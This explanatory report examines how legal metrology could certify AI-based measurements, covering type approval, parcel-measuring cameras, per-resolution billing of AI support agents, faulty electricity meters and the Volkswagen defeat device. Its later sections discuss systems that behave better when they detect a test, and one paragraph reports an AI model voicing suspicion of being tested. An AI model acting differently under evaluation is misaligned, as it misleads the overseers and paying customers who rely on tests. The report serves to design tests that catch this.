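# Certifying AI Measurements: Lessons from the Legal Control of Software-Based Meters

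## Measurements that decide money, and how the law controls them

Legal metrology is the law and practice of controlling measurements used in trade, law enforcement and other official business. It covers shop scales, fuel pumps, electricity meters, breath testers, speed cameras and other instruments whose readings determine what people pay or whether they get a fine. Virtually every country has such rules. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) describes a modern measuring instrument as a simple sensor joined to a complex software system.

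That software can include a machine-learned model. An AI measurement is a quantity or count that such a model produces, wholly or partly, and that determines a payment or a legal duty. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system and gains or loses depending on its readings. Thiel, who works at Germany's national metrology institute, judged in July 2025 that AI was still rare in legally controlled instruments, so most of the experience with these rules comes from conventional software.

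### Why the law steps in

A driver who buys petrol pays for the amount shown on the pump's display. The station owns and maintains the pump, and earns more if it reads high. The driver has no measuring can to check the amount, and can't measure it afterwards because the petrol has mixed with what was already in the tank.

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, advises governments on how to regulate measurement. Its *National metrology systems* (2020) argues that buyers, whether individuals or companies, are at a disadvantage because manufacturers, importers and sellers run the measuring, and buyers generally know little about how it works. It concludes that when the parties' interests in a result conflict, somebody has to act as "an impartial referee", and the state takes that role. *About Legal Metrology*, published by WELMEC, the cooperation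 of European legal metrology authorities, uses the phrase "governmental guarantee".

Legal control benefits honest fuel stations as well as buyers, because those stations compete with others whose pumps give short measure. It also benefits the treasury, which collects duties on measured quantities. Even a 1% error in measuring the world's yearly natural gas consumption would be worth billions of euros, according to OIML.

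No government controls every measurement. OIML suggests that governments choose which ones to control by considering the importance of the market, the kinds of users who need protection, and how well those users can protect themselves. For software, OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (D 31, 2023) adds more specific considerations, among them the value of the goods, the motive for fraud, and whether anyone can repeat the measurement or check it later. Measurements of petrol, for example, are hard to repeat or check later.

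### One fuel pump

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. For the pump, it is the volume of petrol that leaves the nozzle in one sale. Petrol expands as it warms, so a litre contains less fuel on a hot day than on a cold one. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the measurand is the volume as delivered or the volume converted to a standard temperature, such as 15 °C.

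To test the pump, an inspector runs petrol into a metal can of accurately known capacity. The volume in the can is the reference value, a value trusted enough to judge the pump's error against it. The error is a subtraction:

error = indicated value − reference value

Suppose the display shows 20.00 litres and the can holds 19.90. The error is +0.10 litres, and a driver would have paid for a tenth of a litre that never arrived. The maximum permissible error is the largest error the rules allow. With a limit of 0.15 litres either way this pump would pass, and with a limit of 0.06 it would fail. (These figures are invented; real tolerances come with their own arithmetic.)

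The can is trustworthy because a calibration laboratory has compared it with a better standard and stated the uncertainty of the comparison. The laboratory's standards are linked, through more comparisons of the same kind, to those of a national metrology institute, which either realises the definition of the unit itself or ties its standards to those of a foreign institute that does. Metrologists call this unbroken chain of comparisons traceability. It gives the driver and the station a reference that neither controls, and it lets inspectors in different countries use the same litre.

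### The pump from design to repair

Before a pump model goes on sale, its manufacturer submits one or more specimens for examination and testing. If the design meets the legal requirements, an authority grants type approval and issues a certificate. According to OIML, a national legal metrology authority usually does the evaluation itself or supervises designated bodies that do. In the European Union, notified bodies assess instruments before they reach the market. In the United States, the states regulate type evaluation. *Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (2026), a survey by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows type evaluation rules in force in 46 of 53 jurisdictions (the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands).

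A type approval covers the design, so it cannot show that the pump at a particular station measures correctly. That is the purpose of verification, in which someone checks the individual instrument and, if it passes, marks it or issues a certificate. Local authorities often do this, or they license public or private bodies to do it.

Once the pump is in use, inspection begins. An inspector from the local authority visits, tests the pump and checks how the station uses it. OIML gives these authorities the job of rejecting incorrect instruments and ordering their owners to correct, replace or remove them. The authorities also prosecute offences or refer them to a prosecutor. How a country divides this work between national and local offices depends on its political organisation, and some countries have no local offices.

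Private service companies usually repair the pumps, and a technician who can correct a pump can also make it read high. In the NIST survey, 45 of the 53 US jurisdictions have rules on registering such companies. The pump does not have to meet the European requirements while the technician is working on it. Under D 31, a change to a legally controlled parameter may require a new verification afterward, depending on national legislation. If it does, the pump goes through the same check it had when new.

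### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

OIML Recommendations are model regulations for particular kinds of instrument, and member states have undertaken to implement them as far as possible. OIML Documents, including the software text D 31, are informative. D 31 is written mainly for the OIML committees that draft Recommendations, and it applies only to Recommendations that are new or under revision. Although D 31 uses the word "shall" throughout, a requirement in it binds a pump manufacturer only after a committee has included it in a Recommendation and a country has put that Recommendation into law.

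D 31 has had to be revised to keep up with the technology. In *OIML*, a newsletter note on the December 2019 revision, Delak (2020) explained that approval and inspection guidelines had typically not taken account of software and that the people testing instruments often lacked the expertise to analyse it. Machine learning was put on the list for the next revision. The 2023 edition defines a "dynamic module" as legally relevant software (software under legal control) whose behaviour depends on parameters that may change in use, and a note to the definition mentions machine learning.

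Two binding European directives, the Measuring Instruments Directive and a companion directive on weighing instruments, together cover 14 categories of instrument. Thiel cites an estimate that 345 million instruments are sold under them each year. Both directives set "essential requirements", which specify a result but leave the method to the manufacturer. One requirement is that software critical to an instrument's metrological characteristics "shall be identified as such and shall be secured".

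WELMEC's software guides help with that. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026), also called Guide 7.1, is the entry point to the series. Guide 7.2 turns the essential requirements into technical ones, and Guide 7.3 collects solutions that examiners already accept. The guides are "purely advisory", and a manufacturer may use its own solution if it shows with a risk assessment that the solution is adequate. A manufacturer that picks an accepted solution can skip that work. This probably gives the guides more influence than their legal status suggests.

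The central text in the United States is Handbook 44. According to its 2026 edition, *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Chavez Baucom, Benham and colleagues, 2025), the National Council on Weights and Measures (NCWM) votes on amendments at its annual meeting, with input from officials and industry, and NIST gives technical guidance and publishes the result. The handbook becomes law where a state adopts it. As of 1 November 2025, 34 of the 53 jurisdictions in the NIST survey adopted it with each year's updates, 18 relied on an earlier year's version, and North Dakota had its own rules. A requirement that the council adds this year therefore takes effect in most of the country but applies elsewhere only after separate action.

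### A camera that measures parcels

Carriers often charge by a parcel's size. For example, a carrier might mount a camera over a conveyor belt and use a neural network to find the edges of each parcel and work out its length, width and height. The billing system then calculates the freight charge from these dimensions. The carrier, as the deployer, owns the camera and earns more when it overestimates a parcel's size. The sender no longer has the parcel by the time the bill arrives.

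US law already has a category for this parcel camera. NIST's *Multiple Dimension Measuring Devices* (2020), section 5.58 of Handbook 44, applies to devices that determine the dimensions or volume of objects "for the purpose of calculating freight, storage, or postal charges". Under that wording, the scope depends on the device's purpose, so using a neural network doesn't exempt it. The section is still developing, and NCWM's *MDMD Work Group 2026 Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes a proposal to add volumetric devices to the section's title and rewrite the description of the objects it covers.

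Nearly everything about the fuel pump also applies to the camera. The measurand is a set of lengths. The reference is a block of known size, which a laboratory has measured with equipment traceable to the metre. If an edge of the block is 400 mm long and the camera gives 404 mm, the error is +4 mm.

The test's weak point is that it relies on the block resembling real parcels. A pump that measures 20 litres correctly into a can will very likely do the same into a tank, but a neural network might measure a rigid matt block perfectly and mismeasure a sagging bag in shiny film. The choice of test objects therefore matters more than it did for older instruments. Whoever approves the design has to deal with this problem, and a better selection of objects would largely solve it, because each object's dimensions can be measured by other means.

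### An agent that counts its own successes

Some vendors of AI customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves, and the vendor's own system keeps the count. The deployer, the business that uses the agent, is in the same position as the driver because it pays based on a meter the seller runs.

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per "outcome", with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month for deployers who keep another company's helpdesk software. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Intercom had earlier reported more than 7,000 customer teams and an average resolution rate of 67%. At that resolution rate, a deployer with 10,000 conversations a month would pay $6,633, and each percentage point by which the rate was overstated would add $99 to the monthly bill.

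What does the deployer get for its 99 cents? Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the vendor's help page, defines a resolution by what happens after the agent's last answer. Either the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, which makes a "confirmed resolution", or the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", which makes an "assumed resolution". The page works through a number of cases:

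- A customer who is frustrated with the answer and simply leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and the vendor charges for it. If the agent detects the frustration and hands over to a person, there is no charge.
- If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, the vendor deducts the resolution.
- If the agent's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, there is no charge.
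- If the customer asks for a person, the agent asks for more information first (an optional setting) and the customer then goes quiet, the vendor charges.

The last case seems to conflict with an assurance elsewhere on the same page that there is no charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human at any point.

Customers have noticed the gaps. A post on the vendor's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that the deduction misses people who give up on the chat and email or telephone instead. In another thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a staff member acknowledged that the company had wrongly told customers at an event that a human colleague's reply after the agent's answer would prevent the charge. The posts show that buyer and seller can read the same definition differently, though they cannot show how often any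 of this affects a bill.

Zendesk, a competitor, counts differently. It calls automated resolutions "the unit of measurement" for its billing. After a 72-hour wait for any follow-up from the customer, a large language model is used to assess from the conversation whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. The deployer pays for conversations that pass, called "verified" resolutions, but there is no charge for those that fail, called "contained" resolutions. If a customer leaves after a useless answer, Fin's deployer therefore pays 99 cents, while Zendesk's may pay nothing, depending on the model's assessment.

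Vendors can also change the measurand, whereas a petrol station cannot redefine the litre. Intercom moved from billing for resolutions to billing for outcomes, reasoning that success had stopped being binary as the agent improved. Outcomes now include some handoffs to a human, if the deployer has set up the procedure to end that way. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* describes a resolution rate that, from 18 May 2026, counts contained resolutions as well as verified ones. With 50 verified and 20 contained resolutions in 100 conversations, the reported rate would rise from 50% to 70%. The agent would be no better and the bill would be the same, since Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions.

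The resolution count differs most from the pump in its reference value. Some of the contractual definition can be checked from a record, such as whether the customer wrote again in the same conversation, but a reader has to judge whether "ok, I'll try that" confirms anything or whether the agent gave an actual answer. The text may not show whether the customer's problem went away, which is presumably what the deployer thought it was buying. The best available reference is the judgement of people who read a sample of conversations, perhaps after asking some of the customers. People disagree about such things, and no national institute keeps a standard for calibrating their judgements.

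Unlike the driver, the deployer can still examine the evidence after the sale, since Sher explains how to find every conversation behind a charge. But reading each conversation could easily cost more in staff time than the 99 cents at stake. Public inspectors are unlikely to help, because Handbook 44 covers items ranging from scales and taximeters to berry baskets but has no section for a count of this kind.

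### Counts are measurements, labels are not

Is the resolution count a measurement? In D 31, OIML defines measurement as experimentally obtaining quantity values "that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity". The notes add that measurement implies comparing quantities or counting entities, and that the word does not apply to nominal properties. A nominal property, such as blood group or the language of a letter, has no size. Two letters can be in different languages, but one language is not larger than the other and cannot be subtracted from it.

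The parcel camera compares lengths, so it measures. The resolution count is a less obvious case. "Resolved", as a label on a single conversation, is a nominal property. The number of resolved conversations in a month is a count of entities, and that falls within the definition. The bill is thus a measurement that the vendor assembles from labels, and the errors in the labels carry through to it. If the system marks *a* unresolved conversations as resolved and misses *b* that really were resolved, then

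error of the count = *a* − *b*

In a month with 1,000 conversations, the agent might resolve 600. If the count includes 60 unresolved conversations (*a* = 60) and misses 20 resolved ones (*b* = 20), it comes to 640, and the deployer overpays by $39.60. If *a* and *b* are both 60, the count is correct even though 120 labels are wrong. A maximum permissible error on the monthly total would catch the overcharge in the first case and pass the second. That protects the deployer's budget but doesn't help settle a dispute about a particular conversation.

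OIML adds to the definition that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result. This condition may be the harder one for the resolution count to meet. "The customer did not ask again" is a workable description if the parties have agreed to pay for that, but if they meant to pay for solved problems, even a perfectly accurate count would measure the wrong quantity.

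A model that only assigns labels falls outside the definition. Suppose a carrier's model sorts parcels into "standard" and "irregular", and the carrier adds a surcharge to the irregular ones. Money depends on the output, but a single parcel has no indicated value to compare with a reference value, so there is no error in litres or millimetres for the rules to limit. An authority could have experts label a sample of parcels and set a ceiling on the share that the model gets wrong. That share is a quantity, but it describes the model's performance over many parcels and does not show whether a particular sender owes the surcharge. Because the definition is in an advisory text, a legislature could still regulate such models. Rules on identifying software or keeping records would need little change, but the legislature would need something other than a maximum permissible error to decide individual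 cases.

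## Approving a design before it is sold

An application for type approval begins with a file of documents. In D 31, OIML sets out what the file should contain on the software side. The manufacturer has to describe every function of the legally relevant software and every command the instrument accepts, with its effect. For the parcel camera the file would include:

- a list of the software modules under legal control and of the interfaces between them and everything else
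- an account of how accurate the algorithms are, down to rounding and price calculation
- the parameters that need protection, and the means of protecting them
- the software identification (a version number, checksum or hash) and instructions for reading it on a camera in use
- an overview of the hardware, the operating system's security and the minimum computing resources
- the defects that the software can detect, and how it detects them
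- the operating manual

The manufacturer hands over source code only if the OIML Recommendation for that kind of instrument sets a raised risk level. But the manufacturer must always attest that the instrument has no hidden parameters, commands or backdoors. An examiner can't easily check this because, as OIML acknowledges, trying commands at random will generally not uncover an undocumented one.

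### Six methods, two levels

D 31 describes six methods of examination. They differ mainly in whether the examiner works from outside the software or reads it.

| Method | What the examiner does | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | Compares the documented functions with the requirements | The file |
| Functional test of measuring functions | Compares readings with reference values under various conditions | A working specimen and metrological references |
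| Functional test of software functions | Tries to change a protected parameter, for example, or provokes a fault | A working specimen |
| Data-flow analysis | Follows the raw sensor data through every variable and subroutine to the displayed result | Source code |
| Code inspection | Reads the code assignment by assignment, normally in spot checks | Source code |
| Module testing | Feeds known inputs to one module and compares its outputs with the expected ones | Source code and a test environment |

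The normal examination level, level A, uses only the three methods that need no source code. Level B, the extended level, adds one or more of the other methods for most requirements. For example, to check that the algorithms are correct, a level A examiner reads the documents and tests the measuring functions, and a level B examiner also inspects code or tests modules. The two levels are the same for evidence of tampering. The OIML committee that writes a Recommendation chooses the level, may do so separately for each requirement, and must justify choosing level B. It considers the risk of fraud, the area of use, how closely instruments must match the approved type, and the risk of wrong results from operating errors.

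At the normal level, nobody outside the company reads the code. The reasoning is that the examiner can regard the software as verified if the prescribed tests cover all the metrologically relevant features of the instrument that depend on it. That is reasonable for a shop scale, whose relevant features are few and well known. It is much harder to justify for a neural network that measures parcels, because nobody can list in advance every feature of a parcel that might affect the result.

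If the design passes, the authority issues a certificate. On the software side, D 31 requires it to state:

- the identification of every approved software version, and how to display it on an instrument in use
- the seals, event counters or other protections, and how to check them
- the modules under legal control, and whether the instrument supports remote verification or traced updates (authenticated and logged changes after which nobody has to verify the individual instrument again)
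- where relevant, the operating environment and the means of checking the software's integrity

An inspector with this certificate can check at a depot whether the camera runs approved software. The list has no entry for the kinds of object the laboratory tested or for the data used to train a model. A committee could add both in a Recommendation, and they would probably be the most useful entries in the document for a camera whose accuracy depends on the object in view.

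### The European routes to market

A certificate for a design gives no assurance about the factory. The Measuring Instruments Directive therefore combines examination of the design with some control of production, and lets the manufacturer choose among combinations. For dimension-measuring instruments that contain software, a category that would take in the parcel camera, there are four:

- Type examination with production control (modules B and D in the directive). A notified body examines the design and a specimen. It also assesses the manufacturer's quality system for production and audits it periodically.
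- Type examination with product checks (modules B and F). After the same examination of the design, a notified body tests every instrument or a statistical sample from each batch.
- Full quality assurance with design examination (module H1). The notified body examines the design file and supervises a quality system that covers design as well as manufacture.
- Unit verification (module G). The notified body examines and tests one individual instrument, which suits a one-off installation.

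Electricity meters can take any of these routes except unit verification. A type examination certificate lasts ten years, and the manufacturer can renew it.

In practice, approval depends largely on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. An instrument that meets one is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers. The notified body therefore looks mostly for what the standard tests. If those tests miss a fault in the design, production control won't catch it, because production control ensures only that each instrument matches the approved design.

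### What changes when the software has learned

D 31 requires more documentation for a dynamic module, whose parameters may change in use. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm's design in detail, such as the neural network's topology and how it learns, along with the training process and data sets. It must also explain how to check devices in the field after their parameters have changed. The examiner can test only a snapshot, a fixed copy of the module at one moment.

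Training data sets help the examiner decide where to look for errors. If the camera's network learned from 40,000 cardboard boxes and 90 plastic bags, the examiner should test many bags. The data sets also show whether the laboratory's own test objects were among the training examples, in which case a good result on those objects means little.

The requirement to document training applies only to dynamic modules. It therefore excludes a camera whose manufacturer froze the network before sale, although training shaped that camera's errors just as much. An examiner might still get the information under a general provision for extra documentation on complex measuring algorithms, where it is needed to understand them. It would be simpler to require this documentation for any trained model, whether or not it keeps learning.

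The harder problem is what happens between the tested points. Suppose an examiner tests a scale every 5 kg and finds no error above 1 g. If the error can change by at most 0.2 g per kilogram, then at any load between two test points it can't exceed 1.5 g. More generally, take test points a distance *h* apart, with errors no larger than *E* at those points, and an error that changes by at most *L* per unit of distance:

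error between the points ≤ *E* + *L* × *h* / 2

(The figures for the scale are invented.) Engineers have good physical grounds for believing that *L* is small for a load cell. For a neural network, they seldom have a bound tight enough to be useful, and it isn't even clear how to define the distance between a matt box and a shiny bag. In a note, OIML tells its committees that dynamic modules may force them to reconsider traditional assumptions about interpolating or extrapolating performance across an instrument's range. The note offers no replacement method. Its concern seems to apply equally to frozen networks, whose output can also change sharply between similar inputs.

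When it is not clear how to verify a function, OIML recommends, but does not require, that the manufacturer be responsible for developing a method and that the programmer be available to answer the examiner's questions. The manufacturer knows the system best, but it also has an interest in the system passing.

Esche, Meyer and Nischwitz, in *Conformity assessment of measuring instruments with artificial intelligence*, called in 2021 for a standardised procedure. Four years later, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, still knew of no public initiative to qualify AI applications for measuring systems. At METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, they are developing a scheme of 15 test steps, which cover the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence in each of five phases from design to disposal. Under their proposal, the sponsor of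 the test would supply its own list of requirements. This would avoid the wait for a standard, but a manufacturer drawing up its own list could leave out shiny film, through self-interest or oversight.

### Approved electricity meters that misread dimmed lamps

An omission of this kind can cause large errors in electricity meters, even without machine learning. In 2017 the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, reported that some electronic meters gave readings up to 582% above actual consumption, although all the meters were certified and met the legal requirements. At that error, a customer who used 100 kWh would pay for 682 kWh.

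The researchers connected nine meters made between 2004 and 2014 to ordinary products: energy-saving bulbs, LED bulbs, heaters and dimmers. They compared the readings with those of a conventional rotating-disc meter. Five of the nine read far too high in some set-ups, and two read about 30% too low. The worst errors occurred when a dimmer was combined with energy-saving and LED bulbs. The Dutch national metrology institute, VSL, repeated the work and confirmed the results. Frank Leferink, who led the study, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters, though their bills were not necessarily wrong.

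A plain heater draws current in a smooth wave, but a dimmer chops each wave, so the current jumps. According to the University of Twente, the meters that read too high contained a Rogowski coil, a sensor that responds to how fast the current changes. The meter's electronics add up those changes to recover the current. MeterEMI (2020), a summary from the European research project that followed, explains that a steep jump produces a spike large enough to saturate these electronics.

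The approval tests had no such jumps. They used a fixed amount of distortion at one harmonic and a single tone that swept through frequencies up to 150 kHz. A smooth tone shows how a meter responds to each frequency, but doesn't strain the electronics as a sharp edge does. MeterEMI's summary concludes that swept sine waves would never reveal the saturation.

Critics objected that the load was extreme and artificial. One of the Twente researchers had already pointed out that the test used 50 bulbs and an average household has 47, but households rarely run them all through one dimmer, and these bulbs weren't made for dimming. In the European follow-up, *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, Van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) conceded that the dimmed-lamp load was "rather extreme and hypothetical" and recorded currents at real connections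 instead. These included homes, a swimming pool, an ice cream parlour, a livestock farm, a solar installation and an electric vehicle charging plant. The researchers replayed the recordings to 16 meters from ten manufacturers and six countries, on a test rig whose reference energy was uncertain by less than 0.2%.

Some of the site recordings still caused errors of several hundred percent, including in meters that had passed the existing immunity tests. A few meters registered nothing for half an hour. Single appliances tested in the laboratory caused even larger errors, up to 2,500% for one load of about 29 watts. In a real house, other equipment runs at the same time and reduces the effect.

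Errors can also favour the customer. Hartman and van den Brom (2023) described a household that noticed odd readings after installing a remote-controlled switch with a dimming function. Its consumption had been steady at around 250 watts, but with the switch connected the reading fell below zero, although the house had no generating equipment. NPL's *Smart meters running backwards* (2021) reports that the television was on at the time. Later experiments showed that the affected meters read low when the current rose suddenly before the peak of the voltage wave, and high when it did so after the peak.

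These studies don't show how many bills were wrong. Van den Brom and colleagues picked waveforms that they expected to cause trouble, and used an algorithm to choose the 13 most likely to do so from a later batch of recordings. This selection helped them find faults, but it makes the results a poor basis for estimating an average. EURAMET's *European project helps tackling the need for improved smart meter test methods*, an account by the association of European metrology institutes, places the problem in "a few" meter types. The work does establish that approval had not ruled the fault out. Affected customers also had little recourse. According to the University of Twente, a customer could ask for an accredited inspection, but the inspectors used a standard test without the currents that caused the trouble, and the customer had to pay if the meter passed.

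### Getting a new test into the standard

A recording of one cycle of mains current has 20,000 points, too many to put conveniently in a standard. Van den Brom and colleagues therefore replaced the recorded pulses with a few straight lines, and then with simple trapezoids. These produced errors of the same order as the originals, so a standard could specify them with a handful of numbers. The exception was a meter that passed with the recorded pump current and two simplified versions of it, but failed when the researchers added a mirror-image pulse to the trapezoid. The results on similar test signals gave no reason to expect this failure.

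Changing the rules has taken much longer than finding the fault, which came to light in 2015. By November 2023, according to Hartman and van den Brom, researchers had tested more than 70 meters, the Netherlands required new meters to work correctly with all the test waveforms, and a European standards task force was choosing waveforms for the common standard. The old harmonised standard had expired in February 2023. *Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters*, published by the Dutch testing company NMi, reported in July 2025 that the intended replacements for that standard had still not been ratified under the directive. The British standards body BSI has invited comments on a further amendment that would add a test waveform based on the European project's work.

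Smart energy meters now also measure power quality. In *Challenges in the Proper Metrological Verification of Smart Energy Meters*, Bracale, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) tested three units from each of three manufacturers with a simple signal, the mains wave plus one added component. The meters met the standards, yet for some frequencies they reported flicker beyond the permitted network limits when there was none. One model also misread the mains frequency, which the researchers held at exactly 50 Hz. These errors were in readings of power quality, not billed energy, so they are not new evidence of overbilling. Because laboratory time is limited, the researchers recommend looking for the smallest set of signals that exposes the most weaknesses, a lesson that applies to any approval test.

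### Volkswagen

Governments approve cars in much the same way as meters. A laboratory puts a sample car through a fixed set of tests, and an authority certifies the car model. To test exhaust emissions, the laboratory runs the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable analysers to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. On the road, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.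 The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, which made it hard to argue that the Volkswagens exceeded it simply because road driving was too demanding.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's officials then tested the updated cars on the road. They also ran one phase of the standard laboratory test repeatedly, which no official programme does, and saw emissions rise. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that they would not certify the 2016 models without an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the engine software contained a switch.

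The switch in Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. During a test the emission controls worked fully, but otherwise the software turned them down, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at around 11 million. US rules already required manufacturers to declare such software when they applied for approval, but Volkswagen left it out, so the requirement did not stop the cars from being approved.

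Within a week of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car with driving patterns outside the standard programme. The European Union had been preparing on-road tests before the scandal because officials already knew that diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. From September 2017, new diesel models also had to pass a road test, in which they were at first allowed to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. Since September 2020, each member state has also had to check vehicles after approval, testing at least one for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year.

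### Missing inputs and detectable tests

The meters and the cars failed for different reasons, so they need different remedies. The meters misread dimmed lamps because of an unintended fault. The test lacked the currents that triggered it, and adding them should catch the fault in new designs. Adding driving patterns to a published laboratory programme would have worked less well against Volkswagen, whose engineers could have programmed the switch to detect those too. Measuring the car in ordinary use worked, as did departing from the programme in a way that the software didn't cover.

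A learned model can have either fault without anyone intending it. The parcel camera's network may have been trained on few images of bags, much as the meters' designers gave too little thought to dimmers. It may also measure most accurately under test-bench conditions if the manufacturer collected many of its training images there. Its errors would then be small with even lighting, a clean belt and wide gaps between objects, and the approval test would reproduce exactly those conditions. The effect on the sender's bill would be much like that of a switch.

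It would also be harder to find by reading the software. An inspector with the source code of Volkswagen's engine controller could, with patience, have found the branch that depended on the steering wheel. A neural network's code is a short series of arithmetic operations, and the network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that nobody can read that way. The extended examination level therefore adds less assurance for the network itself than for the conventional software around it.

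Large language models can form a notion of being tested, unlike a network that finds the edges of parcels. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic found that this model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, which Anthropic believes makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

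### A test plan for the parcel camera

The examiner first has to settle the measurand, which is the quantity the instrument is meant to measure. For this kind of instrument, European law defines it as the edge lengths of the smallest rectangular box that would enclose the object, but someone still has to decide whether a loose strap counts as part of the object.

The test objects should come from a survey of what the carrier transports. If the survey suggests five shapes and six surfaces, from matt cardboard to shiny film, a laboratory has to measure 30 objects, each only once. Soft bags change shape on the belt, but a technician could fill them with foam that sets hard, which keeps the surface and fixes the dimensions. Testing each object in four orientations, at three belt speeds and under three kinds of lighting gives 1,080 combinations. With three passes of each, at ten passes a minute,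 the programme takes about five and a half hours, so a broad test is practical for this instrument.

The examiner would then check conditions between the tested points. Where the errors are largest, or differ most between similar objects, a technician could turn the object 5 degrees at a time, or dim the lights gradually, and look for jumps in the error. A smooth curve would justify some confidence in the untested angles, while a jump would call for more tests around it.

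Objects in a laboratory will still miss things, so the next stage would follow the example of the meter researchers and go to the site. Staff at a working depot could pull parcels off the belt and measure them by hand. Some should be parcels that look difficult, to find faults. Others should be a random selection, because only those can show how large the errors usually are. (How many to take, and how much error to allow, is a question for sampling rules.)

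To find out whether the camera performs better during an announced test, the examiner could run the same 30 objects through it twice, once in that test and again weeks later, with ordinary labels and mixed in with normal traffic. If the camera overstated lengths by 1 mm in the first run and by 9 mm in the second, something about the test conditions improved its results. The examiner should also include some objects that the manufacturer has never seen. OIML envisages something similar for instruments already in the field, where national authorities may develop their own data sets, particularly for dynamic modules.

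Data-flow analysis would be worthwhile here, even though reading the network's weights is not. The measuring software needs the images, the belt speed and some calibration data, but not the sender's account number or a signal that an inspector has logged in. If either reaches the module that calculates the dimensions, the manufacturer should have to explain why. The examiner needs source code to trace these data flows, which is an argument for choosing the extended level for this part of the examination.

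If a camera does well on everything except bags in shiny film, the authority could still approve it for rigid boxes only and write that limit into the certificate. The carrier would then have to measure its bags some other way.

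## How much error is allowed, and how it is checked by sampling

The maximum permissible error is often smaller for a new instrument than for one already in use. For ordinary US fuel pumps in use, NIST's *Handbook 44* (2025) allows an error of 20 millilitres plus 4 millilitres for each litre shown, on test deliveries of up to 40 litres. On a 20-litre test, that is 0.10 litres. The limit is half that, 0.05 litres, for a pump entering service or returning to it after an official rejection. The pump described earlier, which showed 20.00 litres and delivered 19.90, would just pass in use but fail when new. If the inspector repeats the test, the results must also agree to within 0.04 litres.

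The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Measuring Instruments Directive discussed earlier, allows a cold-water meter an error of up to 2% either way at normal flow rates and 5% at very low ones. The meter must also pass a durability test, after which its error at normal flow may reach 2.5%, provided the reading has shifted by no more than 1.5%. Each member state sets its own limits for meters already in service.

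| Instrument | Limit when new | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| US fuel pump, 20-litre test | 0.05 litres (0.25%) | 0.10 litres (0.5%) |
| US high-capacity fuel pump (over 115 litres a minute) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| EU cold-water meter, normal flow | 2% | National rules |
| EU cold-water meter, very low flow | 5% | National rules |

### When the reference is uncertain too

The inspector's measuring can has its own uncertainty, so the measured error is only an estimate of the pump's real error. OIML (2017), a guide to pass-or-fail decisions, describes the real error with a probability curve, usually a bell curve, centred on the measured error. If *u* is the standard deviation of that curve, the real error has about a 95% probability of lying within 2*u* of the measured error. Metrologists often quote *U* = 2*u* as the expanded uncertainty.

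Suppose *U* is 0.02 litres and the limit is 0.10. A measured error of +0.09 is one standard deviation below the limit, which leaves about a 16% chance that the real error exceeds it. At a measured error of exactly +0.10 the odds are even. An authority can respond in several ways:

- It can compare the measured error with the limit and ignore the uncertainty, as long as the uncertainty is small. OIML calls this shared risk, and typically expects *U* to be no more than a third or a fifth of the limit. Here it is a fifth.
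- It can move the limit inward. To keep the chance of passing a bad pump below 5%, the limit would drop to about 0.084 litres. This protects drivers, but some good pumps would fail.
- It can move the limit outward, to about 0.116 litres, so that it rarely fails a good pump. This protects the station.

A single rule can't favour both sides. OIML prefers shared risk unless a wrong pass would have severe consequences, partly because many error limits already allow for uncertainty and a second allowance would count it twice.

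The treatment of measurement uncertainty can change during an instrument's life. According to WELMEC's *Common application for utility meters (water meters and thermal energy meters)* (2025), a meter passes its conformity tests only if every measured error is below the limit. A market surveillance authority that tests the same meter later can declare it non-conforming only if the average error exceeds the limit plus the measurement uncertainty, *U*. With a 2% limit and an uncertainty of 0.5%, a water meter that reads 2.3% high would fail its conformity tests, but the authority could not later declare it non-conforming. That is reasonable when an authority has to prove a breach, though the household may keep paying for an error above the limit.

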